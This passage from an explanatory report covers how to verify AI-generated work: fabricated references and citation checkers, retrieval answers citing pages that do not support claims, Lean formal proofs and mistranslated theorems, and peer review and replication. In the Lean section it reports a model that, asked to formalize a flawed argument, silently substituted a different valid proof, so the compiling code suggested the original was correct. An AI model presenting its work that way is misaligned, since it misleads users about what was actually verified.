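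The rule in step 4 matters because a search can turn up works that don't exist. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) that Google Scholar creates entries for references it cannot match to any document. An invented reference in one published paper can therefore get its own entry, which the next reader who looks it up may take as proof that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so Elsevier's made-up reference might have passed their check.

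Step 5 is not fully independent of the language model because, according to the documentation, it compares the reference with details that the model provides. If those details are false, RefChecker could accept a fake reference that matches them. A person can rule this out by opening the link that the model also provides.

One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost a little over $200. The bigger burden is the time people spend on false alarms. In the documentation's sample run on *Attention Is All You Need*, a famous 2017 paper, RefChecker reports 55 errors and 15 references it could not verify. One reported error is that the paper cites Minh-Thang Luong, who appears in the database as Thang Luong.

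Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four similar tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. RefChecker detected 32 of the 33 problematic references, more than any other tool, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 problematic ones. The references came from only three documents, and Badalova and Mayr counted wrong details as problems, so the test does not show how often RefChecker wrongly calls a real work a likely hallucination. In the conference study, that rate must have been far lower than 36 in 71, or nearly every paper would have had several real works labeled as likely hallucinations.

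Many false alarms have trivial causes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 5,514 references in survey papers on AI. A program had failed to verify 939 of them, or 17 percent. It had apparently misread the text of 78.5 percent of these, and another 16.4 percent had broken links. The remaining 5.1 percent, less than 1 percent of all the references, appeared to cite works that do not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, also found that most suspicious references cited real works with wrong or variant details. Its manual check confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

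Even a very good checker produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of checkers on 1,119 references, more than half of them hallucinated. The best combination, a rule-based program that passes doubtful cases to a language model, caught 99 percent of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the real ones. These rates may be optimistic, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test. In a more typical collection of 1,000 references with 10 fakes, the same rates would give 10 correct flags and 37 false ones. Claude Opus 4.7, without access to any database, caught 91 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent, which would give 9 correct flags and about 150 false ones in that collection. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more fakes but raised the share of real references it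 wrongly flagged from 41 to 48 percent, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

Someone therefore has to check the flagged references by hand, and can start with the papers that have the most. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, 59 of the 77 papers with at least four unmatched references contained a hallucinated one, compared with about 5 percent of papers with a single unmatched reference. But checking only those 77 papers would have missed 236 of the 295 papers that contained a hallucinated reference.

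### Why real sources can fail to support a claim

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program runs the search and gives the results to the model, which writes an answer with links to some of them. The model can therefore copy web addresses instead of inventing them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 159,580 of the 168,510 web addresses that ChatGPT cited, or 95 percent, came from its search results. All 7,610 addresses that DeepSeek cited came from its search results.

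But the model still generates the sentence next to the link token by token, which doesn't guarantee that the sentence matches the page. The model may combine two pages into a claim that appears in neither, or cite a page on the right subject for something it learned in training. Retrieval therefore helps more with the first question, whether the source exists, than with the fourth, whether it supports the claim.

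Retrieval does not eliminate invented addresses either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8 percent of the addresses from eight models with web search were fabricated. The figure was 10.7 percent for two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent fabricated 13.3 percent of its addresses and OpenAI's only 3.5 percent, so the kind of product matters less than how its developer built it. Another 6.6 percent of the addresses from OpenAI's agent were dead but had once led to real pages, so a dead link alone is weak evidence that a model made up the source.

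### How often sources fail to support claims

Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, some of which their sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. In a separate study, general-purpose models without such tools hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time. The two studies are not exactly comparable, but retrieval probably reduced hallucinations a great deal without eliminating them.

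A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives an example of this kind of error. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, an AI tool from a legal database might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defense under certain conditions. The case is real, but the lawyer discovered only by reading it that it does not support the claim.

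The tools have changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them, and newer evidence on legal questions is patchy. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 case in which someone who wrote court filings admitted taking statements of law from an AI tool by the legal database Westlaw without confirming them. It also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which hallucinated citations did not steadily decline, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from 2024. This seems to conflict with Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely make up a reference, but Queen and Zou tested later models, and on literature reviews rather than law.

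For medicine, *Med-V1* (2026) compares GPT-4o, GPT-5 and human experts on the same questions. The two models' references matched a record in PubMed about equally often, so checking only whether the references exist would have shown little difference between them. But GPT-5 did much better on support, with 2.6 to 8.3 claims per answer supported by the cited sources, compared with 0.2 to 3.2 for GPT-4o. The experts' answers averaged 10.3 supported claims. These are counts rather than percentages, so longer answers have an advantage, and a small language model judged whether the sources supported the claims.

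When a model searches more, its sources can support its claims less well. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it backed the claim. As the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed about the same. The paper suggests that the models had too much material to combine reliably. A user who sees a hundred working links to relevant pages might reasonably assume that the extra searching had made the report more accurate.

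It is often hard to tell whether a source supports a claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) put 11,200 questions to each of ten models with web search and could download only 58 percent of the pages the models cited, partly because many forums block automated visitors. A checker who cannot open a source should mark the claim as unresolved, rather than count it as false or assume it is supported because the link looks respectable.

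A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that compares medical claims with both the text the model retrieved and a large database of biomedical findings. In a test on a standard set of scientific claims, the database contained supporting evidence for about 10 percent of the claims labeled as unsupported or contradicted. For example, it is well established that a lack of vitamin B12 raises blood levels of homocysteine, but the text supplied with that claim did not support it. In such a case, the writer should find a better source rather than delete the claim.

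*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because a source supports a legal claim only for a given jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. The tenant's answer might describe *Harlow* accurately, but the case would still not support the answer if the flat is in another state or if the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2019.

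A reader can make this work easier by asking the model for the page and exact sentence it relies on. Searching the source for that sentence takes seconds, and if it is missing, something is wrong. If it is there, the reader should still read at least the surrounding paragraphs, in case the court went on to reject it.

### The value of a clean reference list

The NeurIPS board, responding to GPTZero's findings, told Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it only to format the reference. That is a fair point about papers with one bad reference, but it would be less convincing for the paper in which GPTZero found 13. Likewise, the content of a paper with no bad references may still be wrong.

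In 2023, when more than half of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, a list with no fakes suggested that somebody had checked it. A model with web search can now produce such a list even if nobody checks it. Suppose 90 percent of a model's claims are true, and that 99 percent of its true claims and 97 percent of its false ones cite a source that exists. Finding that a source exists then raises the probability that the claim is true from 90 to 90.2 percent. If somebody reads the sources and finds that they support 95 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, then finding that a source supports a claim raises the probability from 90 to 97.7 percent.

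Even if every source supports the claim it is cited for, the conclusion may not follow from those claims, or the answer may omit a source that contradicts the conclusion. Suppose section 42(3) does set a 30-day limit and *Harlow* does say what the answer attributes to it, but the answer omits section 45, which exempts landlords who live in the same building. If the tenant's landlord lives upstairs, the tenant could lose the case even after checking every reference in the answer and finding no fault.

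## Formal proof, and whether it proves what was written

A reader who has checked every reference in an answer still has to decide whether the conclusion follows from them. In law, that usually takes a lawyer, but in mathematics a computer program can check it if someone first translates the argument into a language the program can process.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where each expression has exactly one meaning. Leonardo de Moura developed one, Lean, at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express, and mathematicians later adopted it.

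The claim that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short proof on paper. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. In Lean, the user defines "even", states the claim and writes out the steps. Each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result by one of a few fixed rules.

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as a program that builds an object of that type. Programming languages check types, for instance to stop someone multiplying a name by a date, and Lean checks proofs in much the same way. A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check. The steps can come from a person, a language model or another program, however unreliable, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules. When Lean accepts the whole file, programmers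 say that the proof compiles.

Lean users who do not yet have a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, which is stated in Lean with "sorry" where the proof should be. Mathematicians can still prove rigorously what would follow if it were true. Users can also add axioms. Anyone who receives a compiled file therefore has to check that the proof does not depend on a "sorry" or an added axiom, which Lean can list on request. If it depends on neither, the formal statement is proved.

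### The strongest check available

Lean meets all three conditions for an external check. The rules of logic set the standard, a single invalid step fails the check, and Lean's kernel is not a language model, so it does not share a model's sources of error. Its false-pass rate for formal statements is close to zero, though Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, warned in The Indian Express that a bug in the kernel could let invalid reasoning through.

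If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but if the proof fails to compile, the statement may still be true and someone may find another proof. In the GRIM test, by contrast, a failure proves that something is wrong, but a pass proves little.

Mathematicians wanted computers to check proofs because human referees cannot always do so completely. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. The Indian Express reports that this took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

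Language models have made proofs much easier to formalize. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Formalizing can also reveal mistakes that a model's ordinary review misses. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) went through several independent AI reviews, none of which found the gaps in two parts of its argument. The gaps came to light on the second day after the author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper, and the model then repaired them.

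### Three questions about a compiled proof

When a mathematical paper comes with a Lean file that compiles, there are three things a reader might want to know.

1. Is the formal theorem true?
2. Does the formal theorem say what the paper's theorem says?
3. Is the argument in the paper correct?

Lean checks only whether the formal proof proves the formal theorem. The formal theorem is a faithful translation if it means the same thing as the paper's theorem, and someone who understands both has to compare them to check this. Even if the translation is faithful, the paper's argument may still be wrong, because the same theorem can have a correct proof in Lean and a flawed one on paper.

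A formal theorem can differ from the original problem by a single character. In 2022, a reader noticed that an algebra problem OpenAI had used to demonstrate a theorem-proving model contained an f where there should have been a g. Polu (2022), replying for the OpenAI team, agreed that the typo made the problem much easier but said the proof was still valid for the statement as written. The typo was a human error, since student contractors had written the formal statements.

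Definitions can also change a theorem's meaning. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which an author defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. Suppose the equation is x + y = n, where x and y are natural numbers, including 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no such n exists. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore treats n as 0, and Lean accepts whatever the author then proves about it.

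One way to catch a bad translation is to look for a proof that is too easy. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains theorems written in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proofs. The project's instructions to an AI auditor describe a simpler proof, or a disproof, of one of these statements as a wonderful outcome because it would indicate a mistranslation. If a theorem took experts a long paper to prove and its formal version takes three lines, the formal version probably states a different theorem. Failing to find an easier proof is much weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a mistranslated theorem can be just as hard to prove as the original.

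### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how a compiled proof can hide a wrong argument. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they gave to GPT-6 Astra rests on the false claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in this range.

The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The proof has a second mistake, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so their product is not negative there either.

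A user presented the wrong argument as a proof and asked the model to turn it into compiling Lean code. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the correct factorization instead. A user who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

The procedure that Bastounis and colleagues describe encourages such substitutions. The model revises its translation until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but Lean does not compare the result with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never compile, so the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. The model may also replace a correct argument. In another example, the user supplied a valid proof about matrices, and the model's version left out one of the proof's main steps and reached the conclusion using a different property.

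The user could have caught the mistake by asking for each intermediate claim as a separate statement in Lean. Nobody can prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x, so the translation would have stopped there. Stating each claim separately takes longer, and somebody still has to check that each formal statement matches a sentence in the original.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

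The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether their solutions in three dimensions always remain well behaved. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they do not. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the result as a proof that solutions can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in finite time. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

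OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean formalization. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". With a paper like this, readers may be tempted to rely on the Lean file instead of a referee.

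On October 6, Bastounis and colleagues published a comparison of the two versions. One of their examples is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about an equation with a known function F and an unknown solution. The lemma limits the size of the solution's derivatives, which measure how fast it changes, in terms of the derivatives of F. For the solution's derivatives up to order m, the paper uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses those up to order m + 5.

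- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here N⁻¹F is the solution, C and K are constants that do not depend on F, and ‖F‖ with a subscript is the largest size that F and its derivatives reach, up to the order given by the subscript. The Lean theorem is weaker, because showing that m + 5 derivatives are enough does not show that m + 4 are.

The two versions differ because they have different proofs. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies and add up the contributions. In the paper, the four extra derivatives leave contributions that shrink like 1/k³ as the frequency k grows. The waves form a two-dimensional grid, so any power above 2 gives a finite total. The paper's count of derivatives therefore appears to be right, as long as the bound it starts from is right. The Lean proof uses a different lemma, in which the contributions shrink like 1/k⁴, so it needs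 one more derivative.

A second example is a bound on a term that involves the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on a second measure, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other. The paper's argument relies on a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof doesn't use, perhaps because a different route was easier to formalize.

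GPT-6 Astra described each of these differences in about three minutes. The researchers had told it which passage to look at and that they were worried about the translation, so this does not show that it would have found them unprompted. Checking the differences by hand took much longer. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* (2026) reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed work, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

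Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That reply is plausible, and it concedes the researchers' main point. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and the other, which people are trying to read, still needs a referee. But the differences are not evidence of a mistake in the paper. People who formalize a proof by hand also change a lemma when another version is easier to prove, and a lemma with five extra derivatives may work just as well in the final theorem as one with four.

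OpenAI's usual procedure makes such differences likely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) explains that, for ten results announced in August 2026, a model found the arguments, people turned them into papers with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument. The paper and the Lean file are therefore produced separately from the same argument. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the files for all ten main results list no use of "sorry", but still considers specialist judgment necessary. It cites an earlier OpenAI exercise in which a proof attempt that had looked likely to be correct had to be reassessed after experts criticized it.

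### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The argument uses the example of the smallest number for which an equation has no solution. Suppose a textbook makes a simple claim about such a number for a more complicated equation.

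1. If the number exists, the claim makes sense and a faithful translation is possible.
2. If it does not exist, the claim is about nothing, and any version that Lean accepts must have changed its meaning.
3. A perfect translator would therefore have to know, for every equation, whether the number exists.
4. No program can know this for every equation, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem.

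They extend the result to texts with more complicated definitions, and conclude that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem.

The theorem covers all possible texts, including those made to be as difficult as possible. It does not show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper, just as the halting problem does not stop programmers from knowing that most of their programs will finish. The second step is also open to question. A translator could state the number's existence as a separate assumption and write "sorry" in place of its proof. This would preserve what the textbook's author took for granted without settling whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably reply that a claim resting on an unproved assumption is not the claim the author made.

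A failed project at Meta is better evidence of how translation goes in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). Members of the Lean community soon objected. One, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta said it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements, and he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another, Brian Nugent, found that the parts of an algebraic geometry book that the system had proved were already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proofs. These are comments on individual books, not a systematic audit. But Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly by asking other AI models, and these errors got through.

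### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), so readers can learn little from the release about the problems the model failed to solve.

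OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating one citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae cites Scientific American as saying that experts had found the error.

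Of the 719 remaining main results, OpenAI's repository listed 300, or about 42 percent, as formalized in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Lean catches a sign error if the translation follows the written argument. In the cubic example, though, the model removed the error when translating the proof into Lean but left it in the written version. So even for the 300 formalized results, a reader cannot assume that the written argument is sound.

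Mathematicians disagreed widely about the release:

- Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human with the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports.
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that could be serious. According to Infobae, he is mainly worried about the ones without a Lean proof.
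- Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he suspects there will be more errors. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.
- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

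Kontorovich was judging the importance of one result, while the others were judging how far anyone can trust the collection, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The collection is hard to trust partly because many of the texts are hard to read. In an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". An answer from a weaker model, with no external check, is a reason to look more closely at the result but does not refute it.

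### The results of October 26

OpenAI announced another set of results on October 26. One is a proof, in every dimension, of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves behave. Another is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain computing problems cannot be solved much faster than by brute force. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published both manuscripts at once and that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group that will examine and explain the disproof. By early November, experts were only beginning to work out what the two results meant.

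The remaining results concern Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians want a proof that the theory is consistent without approximations, or in their terms that it "exists". This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

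OpenAI said that its model had written an existence proof on September 9 and that the Lean formalization was finished on October 16. It did not publish the 1,147-page manuscript, and let a committee of five physicists decide whether to publish it. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics at Columbia University, reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted on earlier releases called for the details to be published immediately.

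On November 10, the committee declared itself satisfied. It had checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines of code, matched the problem, and it published the code. It withheld the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026). The committee vouched that the theorem had been translated correctly and relied on Lean to establish that it was true, but did not vouch for the written argument. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, though outsiders could not examine the written argument.

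Woit disputes that the theorem solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he quotes Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem, which says "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. Jaffe is on the committee that approved the result, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint, so people who know the problem well take it seriously. But Witten's comment doesn't necessarily mean that the proof is a solution, and Woit's argument is strong unless somebody can show that the proof establishes the further properties.

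People disagree about whether proving the formal theorem would solve the prize problem, not about whether the theorem is true. Lean code cannot settle that disagreement, even if the formal theorem exactly matches the one in the manuscript.

In late November, the committee released the manuscript after what it called a good deal of controversy. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He calls its assessments of the other material, on the theory of the strong nuclear force and a proposed unified theory, highly incomplete. OpenAI had presented the unified theory as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, but Woit objects that it lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of that model. His tone is hostile throughout,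 but anyone with the right training can now check this objection against the manuscript.

### Statutes in code and software tests

The same problem can arise whenever somebody turns a rule into code. Suppose a tenants' association writes a program for the invented section 42(3), which sets a deadline 30 days after the end of the tenancy. The programmer takes the end of the tenancy to be the last date on the lease, and could use Lean to prove that the program adds 30 days correctly for every possible date, including those in leap years. If the Act actually counts from the day the landlord gets the keys back, the program will give many tenants the wrong deadline even though the proof is valid. The railway rules that an expert encoded for RvLLM could contain the same kind of mistake.

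Software tests are a weaker check than formal proof because they cover only the inputs somebody chose, not every possible input. Both compare the program with a formal description of what it should do, and that description can be wrong, as it was in the test that expected 29 April.

The formal statement is often much shorter than the proof, so it is the best part for people to check. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with its Lean version in a few minutes and let the kernel check the 13 million lines of proof. Yang–Mills theory is harder because the statement depends on many definitions, any of which could contain a mistake like the one about the smallest number.

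For a statute, the equivalent is to have a housing lawyer read the coded rule before anyone relies on it, preferably one who did not help write it. The association can also run the program on disputes courts have already decided. If a court set a deadline of 12 May and the program gives 30 April, either the code or somebody's reading of the Act is wrong. If the program gets 40 such cases right, it probably handles ordinary tenancies correctly, but a tenant who kept the keys for an extra week should check whether a tenant in any of those cases did the same.

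## What scientific practice offers as a model

A tenants' association that tests its program on disputes courts have already decided is doing what laboratories call calibration. Science has several such practices because researchers, like tenants, constantly rely on claims they cannot check themselves. Each practice checks a claim against a constraint that the claim's author does not control, and researchers have measured how well most of these practices work.

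### Peer review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually sends the manuscript to two or more specialists who had no part in writing it. They look for faults and recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. Reviewers can catch errors that are visible in the manuscript, such as an unsuitable statistical method, but they rarely can catch a mislabeled sample or invented data.

Peer reviewers also miss most of the errors they could see. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and gave them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, so they missed about 71 percent. Training helped very little. If three reviewers missed errors independently at that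 rate, all three would still miss 36 percent of them. Real reviewers would miss more, because they tend to notice the same easy errors. In a similar experiment by Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), *Who reviews the reviewers?*, 68 percent of reviewers did not notice that an invented manuscript's conclusions did not follow from its results.

The verdict also depends heavily on who the reviewers are. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, the second committee rejects 125 of the 250 that the first accepted.

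Peer review assumes that authors are honest and manuscripts are scarce. Reviewers see the paper but not the laboratory notebook, so they take the author's word for most of how the work was done. In mathematics, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a statement by an advisory group of mathematicians, says that authors should understand their own argument, have verified it and take full responsibility for it. If they have done so, a reviewer can reasonably spend a few hours on the parts most likely to be wrong. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line.

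Manuscripts used to be scarce because they took months to write. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects the growth of the field, but language models have also made papers far quicker to write, while a careful review still takes a specialist hours.

Reviewers do not normally open the references. Spending ten minutes on each of 50 references would take more than eight hours, and ten minutes is rarely enough to read an article. Reviewers are more likely to notice that an important work is missing than that a cited one does not exist. An unfamiliar title arouses little suspicion because nobody knows the whole literature and honest authors have had no reason to make one up.

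### What conferences did about invented references

After invented references began to appear in papers, conferences made authors responsible for them. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, a machine-learning conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever the model wrote. It treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. It can also reject a reviewer's own submission if their review contains them. ICLR uses detection software only to choose papers for a closer look, and acts only if one of the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing finds concrete evidence.

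ACL went further in 2026 and rejected papers it had already accepted. Its reviewers had caught many nonexistent references, but a program flagged more papers in the final checks before publication, and senior organizers confirmed by hand that over 100 of them cited works that do not exist. ACL later decided that these papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

Human confirmation largely deals with false alarms, but it does not answer the NeurIPS board's point that an invented reference need not invalidate a paper's content. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a statistics blogger who writes as Jessica describes how this can happen. A friend of hers, hurrying to meet a deadline, asked a model to fix the formatting of a list of correct references. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend among its authors. Automatic rejection could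 throw out sound work over a mistake that takes a minute to correct, while letting through a paper that misrepresents ten real sources.

Jessica nevertheless thinks the number of fake references and the reason for them should not matter. She argues that conferences would not tolerate invented experimental results, and that references are also evidence for a paper's claims. The comparison is fair if the paper relies on the invented work, but weaker if the authors could delete the reference without changing the argument. Organizers could ask the authors whether the paper relies on it, though with thousands of submissions they may prefer a simple rule. A strict rule would at least be easy to follow, since authors can look up their own references before submitting.

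### Replication

In a replication, other researchers repeat a study with new data. This exposes chance findings and some fraud, because the result has to appear again without the original team. Many peer-reviewed results fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, meaning data that would be surprising if there were no effect, but only 36 percent of the replications did.

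Newer replication projects in other fields have also found many failures. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025) reported on 47 laboratory experiments, and between 15 and 45 percent of them replicated, depending on the criterion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers, and about half of the papers held up. These rates apply only to the fields and periods the researchers sampled.

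A replication can fail because the second team did something differently, even if the original result was right. It can also succeed by repeating the original mistake, for example if both teams use thermometers that read two degrees too high.

Replication also requires enough detail to repeat the work. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, wanted to repeat 193 experiments and could not design any of them from the published paper alone. Language models often give even less detail. If a chatbot says that a landlord owes $5,400 without showing the calculation or citing the statute, the tenant can only ask the question again.

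### Predictions, blinding and reference standards

Suppose a team tests 20 useless treatments, each with a 5 percent chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64 percent, and the team can publish only that one. To prevent this, researchers can preregister a study, which means that before they have any data, they deposit a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyze it. The result must then match a plan that the data could not have influenced.

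*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, such as the standard treatment that new drugs had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

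Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan, and preregistration helps readers only if somebody compares the paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes, for example by leaving out planned ones or adding new ones without saying so. A study that follows its plan can also be flawed because the plan itself was bad.

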